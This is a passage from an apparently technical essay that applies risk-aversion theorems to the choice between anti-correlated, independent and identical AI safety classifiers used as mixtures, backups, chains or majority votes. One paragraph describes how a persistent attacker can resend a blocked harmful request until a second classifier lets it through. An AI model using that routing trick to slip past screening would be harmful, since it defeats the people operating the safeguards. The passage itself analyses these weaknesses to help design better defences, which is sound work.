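For both equivalences, Chateauneuf and Lakhnati assume that the person can compare any two risks, ranks them transitively, is indifferent between risks with the same distribution and does not change their ranking abruptly when distributions change slightly. The result about sure diversification needs only one more assumption, that more money for certain is better than less. The result about mixtures of identically distributed risks needs a stronger one, that the person prefers any risk that offers a better chance of reaching some payoff and no worse a chance of reaching any other. A later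 paper by He and colleagues proves the result about strong risk aversion without this stronger condition, with a milder continuity assumption, and for people who cannot compare every pair of risks. The last change matters for organisations, which may have no settled view on some comparisons.

### Risk aversion as a liking for insurance

Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Insurance Propensity*, characterise weak risk aversion through a choice that looks more like the choice of a backup. Their example is a grape grower who earns 1 unregarding drought but nothing if there is too much rain. Excess rain and drought are equally likely, and two contracts at the same price each pay 1, one after excess rain and the other after drought. Leaving out the price, the grower ends up with:

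| | Excess rain | Drought | Other weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Rain contract | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drought contract | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The contracts have the same distribution, just as the company's three candidate classifiers do. They differ only in how their payoffs relate to the risk the grower already has. A person has a propensity for full insurance if they always like the contract that cancels their risk at least as much as any other contract with the same distribution and price. Maccheroni and colleagues prove that this propensity is equivalent to weak risk aversion, assuming only that preferences are transitive and that the person is indifferent between risks with the same distribution.

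A taste for insurance leads to a preference for a gamble's mean over the gamble itself, even though that taste involves no averages. Consider a gamble that pays 6, −2 and −4 in three equally likely states, with a mean of 0. Its running totals are 6, 4 and 0. Someone who already holds a risk paying those totals could cancel it with a contract paying −6, −4 and 0, leaving them with 0 for certain. A contract paying 0, −6 and −4 has the same distribution but would leave them with 6, −2 and −4, the original gamble. If they like the cancelling contract at least as much as the other one, they like a certain 0 at least as much as the gamble. Maccheroni and colleagues show that every gamble with a mean of zero has the same distribution as the difference between some pair of identically distributed risks.

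If preferences are continuous, strong risk aversion likewise corresponds to a propensity for partial insurance. The contracts can reimburse a fixed share of the loss, or the part above a deductible up to a limit. But according to *Risk-insurance parity* (2025), a propensity for contracts with only a deductible, or only a limit, corresponds to neither weak nor strong risk aversion.

### Indifference and unequal options

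Dekel's definition requires a mixture to be only "at least as good" as its parts, so people who are indifferent to mixing satisfy it. For example, if a company that cares only about expected value finds two risks equally good, they have the same mean, and so does every mixture of them. The company therefore has a preference for diversification in Dekel's sense, but it would pay nothing to diversify. Dekel notes that the results carry over to a strict version of the definition, with strict inequalities throughout. An argument that a company should accept extra costs to diversify requires that strict version and a measure of how much the mixture is worth.

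The definition also applies only when the person finds the options equally good. Chateauneuf and Lakhnati prove that, under their assumptions, a person who satisfies it also finds a mixture of unequal options at least as good as the worse option. The mixture can still be worse than the better option. For example, half of a certain $10 and half of a certain $4 make a certain $7, which nobody who could have the $10 would choose. If the complementary classifier missed 15 kinds of request instead of 10, the company could not tell from a preference for diversification alone whether to mix it with a better model or use only the better model.

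## What preferring to mix antimonotonic risks does and does not imply

Dekel's condition requires a person to like every mixture of equally good risks, while Premise 1 requires them to like only mixtures of antimonotonic ones. He et al. worked out what this narrower preference implies about a person's attitude to risk, and did the same for exchangeable, independent and comonotonic pairs. They assume only a transitive ranking, indifference between risks with the same distribution (law invariance), and a mild form of continuity.

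| A person likes mixing equally good risks that are | Weakly risk averse? | Strongly risk averse? |
|---|---|---|
| antimonotonic | yes | not necessarily |
| exchangeable | yes | yes |
| independent | yes, if continuity is stronger | not necessarily |
| comonotonic | not necessarily | not necessarily |

In the other direction, strong risk aversion implies a preference for mixing any two risks with the same distribution. This covers all exchangeable pairs, but only those antimonotonic pairs whose distributions match. Weak risk aversion implies none of the four tastes. In *Decisions under risk and ambiguity*, a web page introducing this and related papers, Wang describes the antimonotonic result as an equivalence, but the paper proves only one direction and gives a counterexample to the other.

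### From mixing opposites to preferring a sure payment

The proof of the antimonotonic result works by pairing a risk with its mirror image. Take a risk that pays 3 with probability 1/3 and nothing otherwise, so its mean is 1. Lay its payoffs out over three equally likely states in rising order. The mirror image has the same payoffs in falling order, so the two risks are antimonotonic and have the same distribution. Half of each makes a new risk, and the procedure can start again from there:

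| Round | Rising order | Mirror image | Half of each | Range of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 3 | 3, 0, 0 | 1.5, 0, 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 0.75, 1.5, 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75, 0.75, 1.5 | 1.5, 0.75, 0.75 | 1.125, 0.75, 1.125 | 0.375 |

The mean stays at 1 throughout, while the range (the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs) keeps halving. After enough rounds, every payoff is as close to 1 as we like.

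The range at least halves in each round, whatever the starting risk. Let m be the risk's median. The rising and falling copies never both pay less than m or both pay more than m. An equal mix of the two therefore pays at least the midpoint between the lowest payoff and m, and at most the midpoint between m and the highest payoff. These midpoints are half the original range apart.

The argument uses all three assumptions. The taste for mixing applies only to equally good risks, and law invariance guarantees that the two copies in each round are equally good. Transitivity links the rounds, so that the third mixture is at least as good as the original risk, not just as good as the second mixture. (A committee whose majority votes form a cycle could approve every round and still prefer the original risk to the last mixture.) Every mixture is therefore at least as good as the original, and the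 mixtures approach a certain payment of 1. By continuity, the certain payment must also be at least as good as the original, which is what weak risk aversion requires.

The two copies also need to have the same distribution, because antimonotonic risks of different sizes may not cancel. *Reducing risk by merging counter-monotonic risks* (Cheung, Dhaene and colleagues, 2014) shows that merging such positions does not always reduce risk. *On Partial Hedging and Counter-monotonic Sums* (Cheung, Dhaene and Tang, 2011) attributes this to over-hedging. For example, a farmer who loses 10 in a drought might buy a contract that pays 30 in one. The farmer's income then varies by 20 instead of 10, in the opposite direction.

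### Weakly risk-averse people who refuse the mixture

To show that weak risk aversion does not imply the taste, He and colleagues use a person who scores each risk by the formula

mean − variance × |2 − variance|

The second term is a penalty that is never negative and is zero when the payment is certain, so this person always likes getting a risk's mean for certain at least as much as taking the risk. The penalty rises from 0 at a variance of 0 to 1 at a variance of 1, but then falls back to 0 at a variance of 2.

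The risk that pays 3 with probability 1/3 has a variance of exactly 2, so it scores 1, the same as a certain payment of 1. A second such risk pays in a different one of the three states, so the two are antimonotonic. A mix of half of each pays 1.5 with probability 2/3. Mixing lowers the variance to 1/2, which raises the penalty to 3/4 and leaves a score of 1/4. If the second risk is instead independent of the first, the mix has a variance of 1 and scores 0.

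The example is artificial. The definition of a risk preference doesn't require a person to prefer more money to less, and this person sometimes does not. A free lottery ticket with a one-in-five chance of paying 5 has a mean of 1 and a variance of 4, so it scores −7, which is worse than having no ticket.

A defender of premise 1 might therefore hope that sensible weakly risk-averse people do like antimonotonic mixtures. Dual utility shows that ruling out such oddities is not enough. Take someone who treats a probability of 1/3 as 0.3 and a probability of 2/3 as 0.5, with straight lines between these points and out to 0 and 1. This person never overrates the chance of doing better, so they are weakly risk averse, and they always prefer more money to less. They value the same options as follows:

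| Option | Score by the variance formula | Value to the dual-utility person |
|---|---|---|
| Certain payment of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One risk alone | 1 | 0.9 |
| Half of each, independent | 0 | 0.8 |
| Half of each, antimonotonic | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The antimonotonic mixture doubles the chance of winning something but halves the prize. This person gives less weight to the second third of probability than to the first, so the trade is bad for them. They even prefer the independent mixture to the antimonotonic one, which lacks the independent mixture's one-in-nine chance of the full 3.

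### People who like antimonotonic mixtures but not safer risks in general

The converse of the other implication also fails. Someone can like every antimonotonic mixture without being strongly risk averse. He and colleagues get this from a theorem by Aouani, Chateauneuf and Ventura, in *Propensity for hedging and ambiguity aversion*, which Principi and colleagues later extended. The theorem's original subject is choice without known probabilities, but it applies to dual utility as a special case. There, a person likes all antimonotonic mixtures exactly when their weighting function f satisfies

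f(a) ≤ f(a + b) − f(b) ≤ 1 − f(1 − a)

for all probabilities a and b that add up to no more than 1. In words, adding a given amount to the chance of a payoff counts least when the chance starts at zero, and most when the addition makes the payoff certain. The condition puts no order on the steps in between, whereas strong risk aversion requires each step to count at least as much as the one before.

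The dual-utility person from the previous section, who preferred a more spread-out risk to a less spread-out one, meets this condition. They treated probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 as 0.1, 0.45 and 0.6, so the four steps of 0.25 from 0 to 1 count for 0.1, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.4. The first is the smallest and the last is the largest, as the condition requires, but the third is smaller than the second.

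This person values a coin flip between 0 and 20 at 9. Half of that flip plus half of its mirror image pays 10 for certain, which they value at 10, so they prefer the mixture. Half each of two independent flips pays 0, 10, 10 or 20 with equal probability. They value that at only 7, so they would rather stake everything on one flip than split the stake between two independent ones. A company with these preferences would satisfy premise 1 but refuse ordinary diversification across independent risks.

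### Exchangeable, independent and comonotonic pairs

The two independent flips are also exchangeable, so refusing to mix them violates a preference for mixing exchangeable risks. He and colleagues apply the mirror-image method to noise to prove that this preference is equivalent to strong risk aversion. Suppose Y is X plus noise that averages zero for each value of X. The proof keeps X fixed and pairs the noise with its mirror image separately at each value of X. The two resulting risks are exchangeable, and mixing them equally leaves X in place while at least halving the range of the noise. Repeating this removes the noise, so X is at least as good as Y. The paired risks are usually not antimonotonic, since both rise when X does, so a preference for mixing antimonotonic risks alone does not give this result.

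For independent pairs, the counterpart of the mirror-image method is to average more and more independent copies of a risk. By the law of large numbers, the average settles near the mean, but its range need not shrink. The average of 1,024 coin flips between 0 and 20 is almost certain to be near 10, yet it could still be 20. Someone who values every risk by its highest possible payoff would value both a single flip and this average at 20. They have no objection to mixing independent risks, but they prefer a single flip to a certain 10. He et al. exclude such people with a stronger continuity condition, under which a possibility stops mattering as its probability shrinks to zero. With that condition, a preference for mixing independent risks implies weak risk aversion, but still not strong risk aversion.

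Comonotonic risks do not hedge each other, so a taste for mixing them is compatible with loving risk. Under dual utility, the value of a comonotonic mixture is the weighted average of its parts' values, so two equally good comonotonic risks make an equally good mixture, whatever the person's attitude to risk. Someone who treats each probability as its square root values the coin flip between 0 and 20 at about 14 and strictly prefers more spread-out risks, but still passes the comonotonic test.

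Strong risk aversion does not guarantee a preference for antimonotonic mixtures when the distributions differ. In an example from He and colleagues, a person scores a gamble by subtracting the fourth root of its variance from its mean. A certain 1 scores 1, and so does an even chance of 1 or 3, which has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. The two are antimonotonic because a constant is antimonotonic with everything. But half of each gives an even chance of 1 or 2, which scores only about 0.79. This person's preferences are also odd, since they rank the mixture below a certain 1 even though it never pays less than 1.

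All of these results assume that risks have finite means, and mixing can backfire when they do not. Wang describes a result, proved with Yuyu Chen and Paul Embrechts, that for some independent losses so heavy-tailed that their mean is infinite, a weighted average is at least as likely as a single loss to exceed any given amount. Anyone who prefers smaller losses would then choose not to diversify, whether or not they are risk averse. A company's own losses are limited by what it owns, so the problem is more relevant to harm to other people.

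### Indifference to mixing

He and colleagues also show that, for continuous preferences, indifference to mixing antimonotonic risks with the same distribution is equivalent to risk neutrality. A risk-neutral person is indifferent between every risk and its mean. If they also prefer more money for certain to less, they must rank all risks by their means.

Maccheroni and colleagues reach risk neutrality from a different starting point. Suppose someone already faces a risk and can add one of two payoffs that have the same distribution. If they never care how the added payoff depends on the risk they already have, they are risk neutral. A company that dislikes risk, or is otherwise not risk neutral, must therefore care in at least some cases how its risks depend on each other.

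### Whether the theorem supports premise 1

Premise 1 needs a reason for a sensible deployer to prefer mixing antimonotonic risks. The theorem cannot supply that reason, because it assumes the preference and derives weak risk aversion from it. Weak risk aversion may well be sensible, but that does little to support the preference, because a person can be weakly risk averse without having it. The dual-utility person who values one risk at 0.9 and the antimonotonic mixture at 0.75 is weakly risk averse and lacks the preference.

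Strong risk aversion offers a better argument, because it implies a preference for mixing two risks whenever they have the same distribution, as the risks from the company's classifiers do. But this argument requires showing that a sensible deployer is strongly risk averse, which would make the theorem about antimonotonic pairs unnecessary.

A defender could instead treat the preference as basic, and He and colleagues lean toward this view. Maccheroni and colleagues similarly describe a preference for partial insurance as easy to understand and normatively compelling. Because that preference is equivalent to strong risk aversion, accepting it would commit a deployer to more than premise 1 does. Both starting points are reasonable, but they rest on judgments about particular choices, and the theorems give someone who does not share those judgments no reason to adopt them.

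### Ranking mixtures by dependence

Premise 1 does not by itself give a deployer a reason to choose anti-correlated systems over independent ones. It compares a mixture with its parts, implying that half of each of two antimonotonic risks is at least as good as either risk alone. Choosing between the complementary model and the unrelated one requires comparing two mixtures, which the premise does not cover.

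Strong risk aversion does settle it. Suppose the company could hold half of each classifier's risk, so that it lost $25,000 when one failed and $50,000 when both did. Each classifier fails with probability 0.1:

| | Lose nothing | Lose $25,000 | Lose $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Antimonotonic failures | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |

Moving a probability of 0.02 from the middle outcome in the second row to the two ends, half to each, gives the first row. This change is a mean-preserving spread, so a strongly risk-averse company likes the second row, the antimonotonic mixture, at least as much as the first.

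The same reasoning works for risks with many payoffs. Suppose that in two equally likely states one risk pays 0 and 10 and another pays 0 and 6. If they rise together, the totals are 0 and 16. If they move in opposite directions, the totals are 6 and 10, which have the same mean but are closer together. Each time we swap one risk's payoffs between two states in this way, the total becomes less spread out, and we can continue until the risks don't move together in any pair of states. For any two given distributions, therefore, only an antimonotonic pair gives the total that ranks highest in the concave order.

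The converse also holds. Maccheroni and colleagues call one payoff a better hedge than another if the two have the same distribution and the first is less concordant with the risk a person already faces. They prove that a person with continuous preferences is strongly risk averse if and only if that person always likes the better hedge at least as much as the other payoff. *Risk-insurance parity* shows that a much smaller test is enough. Suppose a firm faces a loss and can receive either half of that loss back or a payment with the same distribution tied to some other index. If the firm has continuous preferences and likes the first offer at least as much whatever the distribution of its loss, then it is strongly risk averse.

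Weak risk aversion guarantees a preference for the antimonotonic mixture only when the hedge is perfect, because only a perfect hedge makes that mixture a certain payment. Otherwise, a weakly risk-averse person can prefer the independent mixture, as did the dual-utility person who valued it at 0.8 and the antimonotonic one at 0.75.

Liking every antimonotonic mixture is not enough in general either. Consider again the person who treats 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 as 0.1, 0.45 and 0.6, and let X pay 0, 20, 40 and 60 in four equally likely states:

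| Second risk | Its payoffs | Half of X and half of it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antimonotonic with X | 20, 20, 0, 0 | 10, 20, 20, 30 | 17 |
| Not antimonotonic with X | 20, 0, 20, 0 | 10, 10, 30, 30 | 19 |

The two candidates for second place have the same distribution, and this person picks the one that offsets X less.

The argument is stronger for safeguards that simply fail or work. If two of them have the same failure rate, no higher than one half, and cause the same loss, a dual-utility person who likes antimonotonic mixtures will also rank the antimonotonic half-and-half mixture at least as high as any other. In the company's example, replacing independent failures with antimonotonic ones raises the chance of avoiding the full loss from 0.99 to 1 and lowers the chance of losing nothing from 0.81 to 0.80. Both chances change by 0.01, and the condition on f requires the change that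 ends in certainty to count at least as much as the other. So under dual utility, premise 1 supports anti-correlated classifiers over independent ones, provided that the company holds half of each risk.

### Antimonotonic mixing under expected utility

The distinctions in this section mostly disappear if the deployer maximises expected utility. Principi and colleagues prove that, for such a person, liking antimonotonic mixtures, liking all mixtures and having a concave utility function are equivalent. They assume only that utility is continuous along mixtures and that at least one event is neither certain nor impossible. Wakker and Yang had already shown in 2019 that liking comonotonic mixtures is also equivalent to having a concave utility function.

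Part of the proof is short. If u is not concave, there are two payoffs whose midpoint has less utility than the average of their utilities. Suppose payoffs of 0, 10 and 20 have utilities of 0, 4 and 10. A coin flip between 0 and 20 has an expected utility of 5, and so does its mirror image. Half of each pays 10 for certain, which has a utility of only 4. Someone with these utilities therefore rejects this antimonotonic mixture, so anyone who accepts all such mixtures must have a concave u. Principi and colleagues need a longer argument when no event has a probability of one half, because a bet and its mirror image are then not equally good.

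Antimonotonic pairs are where a failure of risk aversion shows most clearly. Suppose someone's utility is the square of the payoff, and a coin decides between two outcomes:

| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| Second gamble | 12 | 16 | 200 |
| Second gamble reversed | 16 | 12 | 200 |
| Half of the first and half of the second | 6 | 18 | 180 |
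| Half of the first and half of the reversed second | 8 | 16 | 160 |

This risk lover dislikes both mixtures but loses twice as much from the antimonotonic one. Principi and colleagues conclude that tests of risk aversion need only cover cases like this, where hedging is at its maximum. Such a test only requires checking whether a person likes a mixture at least as much as its parts. Unlike a comparison between a risk and its mean, it also works when nobody knows the probabilities needed to calculate the mean.

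For premise 1, this means that a company that maximizes expected utility has no separate attitude towards antimonotonic risks. It satisfies the premise exactly when its utility function is concave, in which case it likes all other mixtures too. It then also ranks antimonotonic mixtures at least as high as independent ones with the same parts, because weak and strong risk aversion coincide under expected utility. For such companies, the premise amounts to the claim that a sensible deployer is risk averse.

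### What the extra offsetting is worth

Premise 1 allows indifference to mixing, so to decide whether a complementary model is worth a higher price, the company has to know how strongly it dislikes risk. The company that assigned a utility of −1 to losing $5,000 and −20 to losing $50,000 can serve as an example. Suppose it also assigns −7 to losing $25,000, with straight lines between these points and zero for no loss, which makes its utility function concave. All three options below have an expected loss of $5,000 per harmful request:

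| Option | Expected utility | Equally bad certain loss |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier's risk alone | −2.00 | $8,333 |
| Half of each, independent | −1.46 | $6,533 |
| Half of each, antimonotonic | −1.40 | $6,333 |

Replacing one classifier's risk with half of each of two independent risks is worth about $1,800 to this company. Making the failures antimonotonic is worth about another $200. If the model with antimonotonic failures cost $300 more per harmful request than the independent one, the company would do better with the independent one, even though it strictly prefers to diversify.

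## Dividing work between systems and using one to back up another

Premise 2 says that adding a second safeguard is diversification across antimonotonic risks. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, similarly liken spare military units to a spread of investments, but they reserve the name "portfolio diversification" for cases where the planner uses the output of every unit and not only the best. Their example is Germany during the Second World War, which defended its cities with both fighter aircraft and anti-aircraft guns, and the losses that each inflicted on enemy bombers added up. The United States, in contrast, built bombers, submarine-launched missiles and land-based missiles so that any one of them could by itself do the intended damage to the Soviet Union. A backup AI system is more like the American case, which is a problem for premise 2.

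### Three ways to use two systems

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, each fail with probability 0.05, and a complete failure costs L. The company can divide the work between them, use one to back up the other, or build a chain in which both have to work.

To divide the work, the company might have A screen requests from half of its customers and B screen the rest. The state here is something that affects many requests at once, such as a new trick for getting past classifiers that spreads online. If the trick defeats only A, the company loses half of L. In each state, its loss is the average of what it would have lost using A alone and what it would have lost using B alone, so this arrangement is a mixture.

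With a backup, both systems screen every request, and harm follows only if both fail. Engineers call this a one-out-of-two system. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of an emergency cooling system with two pumps, which works if at least one pump starts.

A chain of two systems fails if either system fails. For example, if one AI agent writes payment instructions and another carries them out, an error by either can send money to the wrong place.

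| Failures of A and B | Divided work: mean loss | Divided work: variance | Backup: chance of harm | Chain: chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comonotonic | 0.05L | 0.0475L² | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Independent | 0.05L | 0.02375L² | 0.0025 | 0.0975 |
| Antimonotonic | 0.05L | 0.0225L² | 0 | 0.10 |

When the work is divided and failures are comonotonic, the company loses L with probability 0.05, so the variance of its loss is 0.05L² − (0.05L)², or 0.0475L². If the failures are independent, the variance is half as large. If they are antimonotonic, the company loses half of L with probability 0.10, so the variance is 0.10 × 0.25L² − (0.05L)², or 0.0225L².

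When work is divided between two systems, dependence between their failures changes only the spread of the loss. In a backup or a chain, it changes the chance of harm, in opposite directions for the two arrangements. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a program's failures as a set of demands that it cannot handle. A backup arrangement fails on demands in both systems' sets, and a chain fails on demands in at least one. Moving the two sets apart shrinks their overlap and enlarges their combined area by the same amount, so the last two columns of the table add up to 0.10 in every row.

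Splitting traffic does not always produce a mixture. If the company sends a single dangerous request to A or B at random, only one system handles it. The request gets through with probability 0.05 regardless of how the failures of A and B are related, and the loss is either L or zero. Dividing the work therefore helps only against failures that affect many requests at once.

### Why a backup is not a mixture

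Dividing work between A and B gives a payoff of λX + (1 − λ)Y, where X is A's payoff, Y is B's and λ is A's share of the work. He and colleagues use this form to define diversification. A backup gives the higher of X and Y in each state, and a chain gives the lower. If only A fails, an equal mixture loses half of L, a backup loses nothing and a chain loses all of L. No single λ lets a mixture match a backup in every state, because avoiding any loss requires a λ of 0 when only A fails and a λ of 1 when only B fails.

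Using one system to back up another never yields less money than using either alone, so anyone who prefers more money to less will accept a free backup. The diversification theorems concern attitudes to the spread of payoffs, and those attitudes don't affect this choice.

Attitudes to spread are also irrelevant to the choice between backups with different forms of dependence. Under expected utility, a company with wealth W and a backup has an expected utility of

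u(W) − (probability that both fail) × [u(W) − u(W − L)]

The bracketed term is positive for anyone who would rather keep L than lose it, so a lower chance of joint failure always raises expected utility. This holds whether u is concave, linear or convex, so a risk-seeking company would rank the three backups in the same order as a risk-averse one.

Blanken and Lepore's calculation, for example, assumes a planner who cares only about the expected payoff. A task is worth V, each unit costs C, and each succeeds with probability p. A second unit that succeeds independently of the first is worth its cost if p(1 − p)V is greater than C. If the second unit always succeeds when the first fails, the condition becomes (1 − p)V greater than C, which is easier to meet. By the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, this is possible only if each unit succeeds at least half the time. For units that succeed 95% of the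 time, the planner would pay up to 0.0475V for an independent backup and up to 0.05V for one that never fails when the first does.

The link between risk aversion and insurance that Maccheroni and colleagues established does not support Premise 2, because their theorem compares contracts with the same distribution of payments. A backup acts like a contract that repays L whenever A fails and B works, but different backups repay with different probabilities. A backup that fails whenever A does never repays anything, an independent one repays with probability 0.0475, and an antimonotonic one repays with probability 0.05. The company would prefer the antimonotonic backup because it repays L more often, even if the company had no interest in hedging.

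Premise 2 is therefore false of backups, which are what the company in the example wants. The conclusion still holds, because it needs only the much weaker premise that the deployer prefers less harm to more. Such a deployer should favour a backup with fewer joint failures over an equally priced one with more. Dung and Mai's argument from the probability that several techniques fail together is already of this kind. The diversification theorems apply to companies that divide work between systems, for instance because running both on every request would take roughly twice the computing power.

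### When either failure is enough

In a chain, where harm occurs if at least one system fails, a deployer who took premise 1 as a reason to seek antimonotonic failures would choose the worst pair available. If each system fails with probability 0.05, the probability of harm is 0.10, twice that for two systems that always fail together. This holds for any degree of risk aversion, because the expected-utility formula for a chain is the same as for a backup, with "both fail" replaced by "at least one fails".

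Some arrangements of safeguards look like backups but are chains. In Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage system, a harmful conversation gets through if the probe fails to flag it or the classifier then clears it. Suppose the company in the example used its present classifier as the first stage and the complementary model as the second. Each misses 10 kinds of harmful request, with no overlap, so 20 kinds would get through. If the near copy were the second stage instead, only 10 would.

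Divided work can also become a chain when attackers are persistent. If the company assigns each request to A or B at random, an attacker blocked by A can resend the request until it reaches B, so the request eventually gets through if either classifier misses it. With antimonotonic classifiers, this doubles the number of tricks that work instead of halving the company's loss from each new trick. Assigning each customer permanently to one classifier would help only if attackers could not open several accounts.

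### What a lower chance of joint failure is worth

A defender of the original argument can reply that wanting fewer joint failures does not settle how much to pay for them. That does depend on the deployer's attitude to risk. In the company's example, the unrelated model leaves a joint failure rate of 0.01 and the complementary model leaves none. Suppose the deployer has wealth of 100 and would lose 90 in a joint failure. The most it should pay to go from the unrelated model to the complementary one is the amount d that makes it indifferent:

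0.99 × u(100) + 0.01 × u(10) = u(100 − d)

This is a special case of a formula for willingness to pay in *Prevention and precaution*, a survey of the economics of loss prevention by Courbage, Rey and Treich. For a risk-neutral deployer, whose utility equals its wealth, the left side is 99 + 0.1 = 99.1, so d is 0.9, which is the expected loss (0.01 × 90).

With logarithmic utility, each tenfold increase in wealth adds the same amount of utility. Using logarithms to base 10, the left side is 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 1, or 1.99. The wealth whose logarithm is 1.99 is about 97.72, so d is about 2.28. A risk-seeking deployer whose utility is the square of its wealth would pay too, but only about 0.50:

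| Utility of wealth w | Attitude to risk | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|
| w² | risk seeking | 0.50 |
| w | risk neutral | 0.90 |
| log w | risk averse | 2.28 |

All three deployers want the complementary model, and the risk-averse one would pay about two and a half times as much for it as the risk-neutral one. The risk-averse company from the earlier example, which would lose $50,000 from each missed request, would pay up to $1,000 per harmful request to have the complementary model as a backup, while a risk-neutral company would pay up to $500. When the work was divided between systems, making independent failures antimonotonic was worth only about $200 to the risk-averse company and would be worth nothing to a risk-neutral one.

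However, more risk-averse people would not always pay more for a better backup. Economists separate spending that reduces the size of a loss, such as on sprinklers, from spending that reduces its probability, such as on stronger locks. A better backup, like a stronger lock, reduces the probability of a loss. Courbage and colleagues report a result by Dionne and Eeckhoudt that more risk-averse people always spend more on reducing the size of a loss, but do not always spend more on reducing its probability.

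In an earlier example, each classifier misses 60% of skilled attackers' requests. Going from independent to antimonotonic failures would cut joint misses from 36% to 20%. With the same wealth of 100 and possible loss of 90, a risk-neutral deployer would pay up to 0.16 × 90, or 14.4, for this change. The deployer with logarithmic utility would pay only about 7.8, because it would still face a one-in-five chance of the loss, and the payment would come out of the 10 it had left.

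*Paying to Improve Your Chances* (McGuire, Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1991) explains the pattern by comparing such spending with insurance and gambling. Paying to reduce a small chance of a bad outcome is like buying insurance, so more risk-averse people pay more for it. When the bad outcome is likely, paying to reduce its chance is more like buying a lottery ticket, so more risk-averse people pay less. The probability at which this switch happens depends on the people and the amounts involved. The effect of risk aversion is clear in advance only when the spending removes the risk completely, because a more risk-averse person will buy certainty whenever a less risk-averse person would.

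The reply therefore gives risk aversion a smaller part in the argument than premise 1 did. A risk-averse deployer should pay more than the expected loss for a better backup that would eliminate rare joint failures, but it may rationally pay less on cases so hard that joint failures would remain common. A firm whose losses cannot exceed what it owns may also pay less than the full harm would justify, a problem covered in the section "Who bears the loss and how people react to a second safeguard".

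### Majority voting

With three systems, a company might do whatever at least two of them recommend. The vote then fails when two or more systems fail. If each system fails with probability 0.05, the vote is more reliable when fewer failures coincide, as with a backup. It fails with probability 0.05 if the systems always fail together, 0.00725 if they fail independently, and 0 if no two ever fail on the same case. Littlewood cites hardware figures on the effect of shared failures. To keep the failure probability of a two-out-of-three system below 0.001, engineers could use independent components that each fail with probability 0.018, but with realistic shared failures they would need components that each fail with probability below 0.005.

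On hard cases, negative dependence can make voting much worse. Suppose three systems each fail with probability 0.6 on some class of cases, and that exactly two of them fail together with probability 0.9, each pair being equally likely, while none fails otherwise. Any given pair then fails together with probability 0.3, compared with 0.36 if failures were independent, so every pair is negatively correlated. Yet the majority is wrong in 90% of these cases. With independent failures it would be wrong in 64.8%:

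| Pattern of failures, each system failing with probability 0.6 | A given pair fails together | Majority fails | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly two fail in 90% of cases, none in 10% | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.36 | 0.648 | 0.216 |
| Comonotonic | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| All three fail in 40% of cases, exactly one in 60% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The systems in the top row would make a perfect backup, because at least one of them always works, but they would be very poor at voting. The bottom row would make a poor backup but has the best vote that these failure rates permit, even though every pair of systems is positively correlated. Two failures are enough to defeat the vote, so when all three systems fail together, the third failure makes no difference to the result. In the top row every failure counts towards defeating the vote, and the one correct system is outvoted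 in nine cases out of ten.

*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) measures the effect of disagreement on a vote as the members' average error minus the error of the vote. The effect can be negative, as in the top row, where it is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. Researchers call disagreement "good" when it lowers the error of the vote and "bad" when it raises it. Because the majority outvotes a dissenting member, that member's vote does no harm if it is wrong but is wasted if it is right.

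In *Is Independence Good For Combining Classifiers?*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues calculated how much dependence between classifiers can change the accuracy of a majority vote. They listed all 28 ways in which the right and wrong answers of three classifiers could overlap if each was right on 6 of 10 objects. The vote was right on 9 objects in the best case and 4 in the worst, compared with an expected 6.48 for independent classifiers. It beat the independent figure in 12 of the 28 cases and did worse than a single classifier in 5. Swapping right and wrong answers in their best case gives the top row of the table. The dependence that most improves a majority vote when classifiers are usually right therefore harms it most when they are usually wrong.

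A company cannot work out how accurate the vote will be from each classifier's accuracy and the dependence between pairs. In two of the 28 cases, every pair of classifiers is right together on 3 objects and wrong together on 1, yet the vote is right on 9 objects in one case and 7 in the other. In a later paper, *Limits on the majority vote accuracy in classifier fusion*, Kuncheva, Whitaker and colleagues (2003) conclude that negative dependence between pairs helps but has no straightforward relationship to the vote's accuracy. They find that the largest gain over a single classifier requires every pair to have the same negative dependence.

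Tests of AI models show that voting can discard correct answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models chose the right answer to 84.3% of multiple-choice questions. The best single model got 90.5% right, and for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. Voting among repeated answers from a single model can also fail. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found that it made two small models less accurate on most of a set of hard science questions, although it slightly raised their average accuracy.

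The 15 models could not simply have acted as backups for one another, because nothing in their answers showed which one to trust. A company that screens requests has an easier problem if it treats blocking as the safe action, because it can let any one classifier block a request. Only one classifier then has to be correct to prevent the harm.

### False alarms

Blocking is safe only when the request is harmful. Classifiers also block harmless requests by mistake, and if either of two classifiers can block a request, a harmless one gets through only if both let it pass. If the two never make errors on the same request, together they block every harmful request, but their false alarms add up, so they also block the most harmless requests possible given their individual error rates.

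Suppose each of two classifiers misses 5% of harmful requests and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. In a stream of 10,000 harmful requests and a million harmless ones, the totals would be:

| Errors of the two classifiers | Harmful requests that get through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Comonotonic | 500 | 4,000 |
| Independent | 25 | 7,984 |
| Antimonotonic | 0 | 8,000 |

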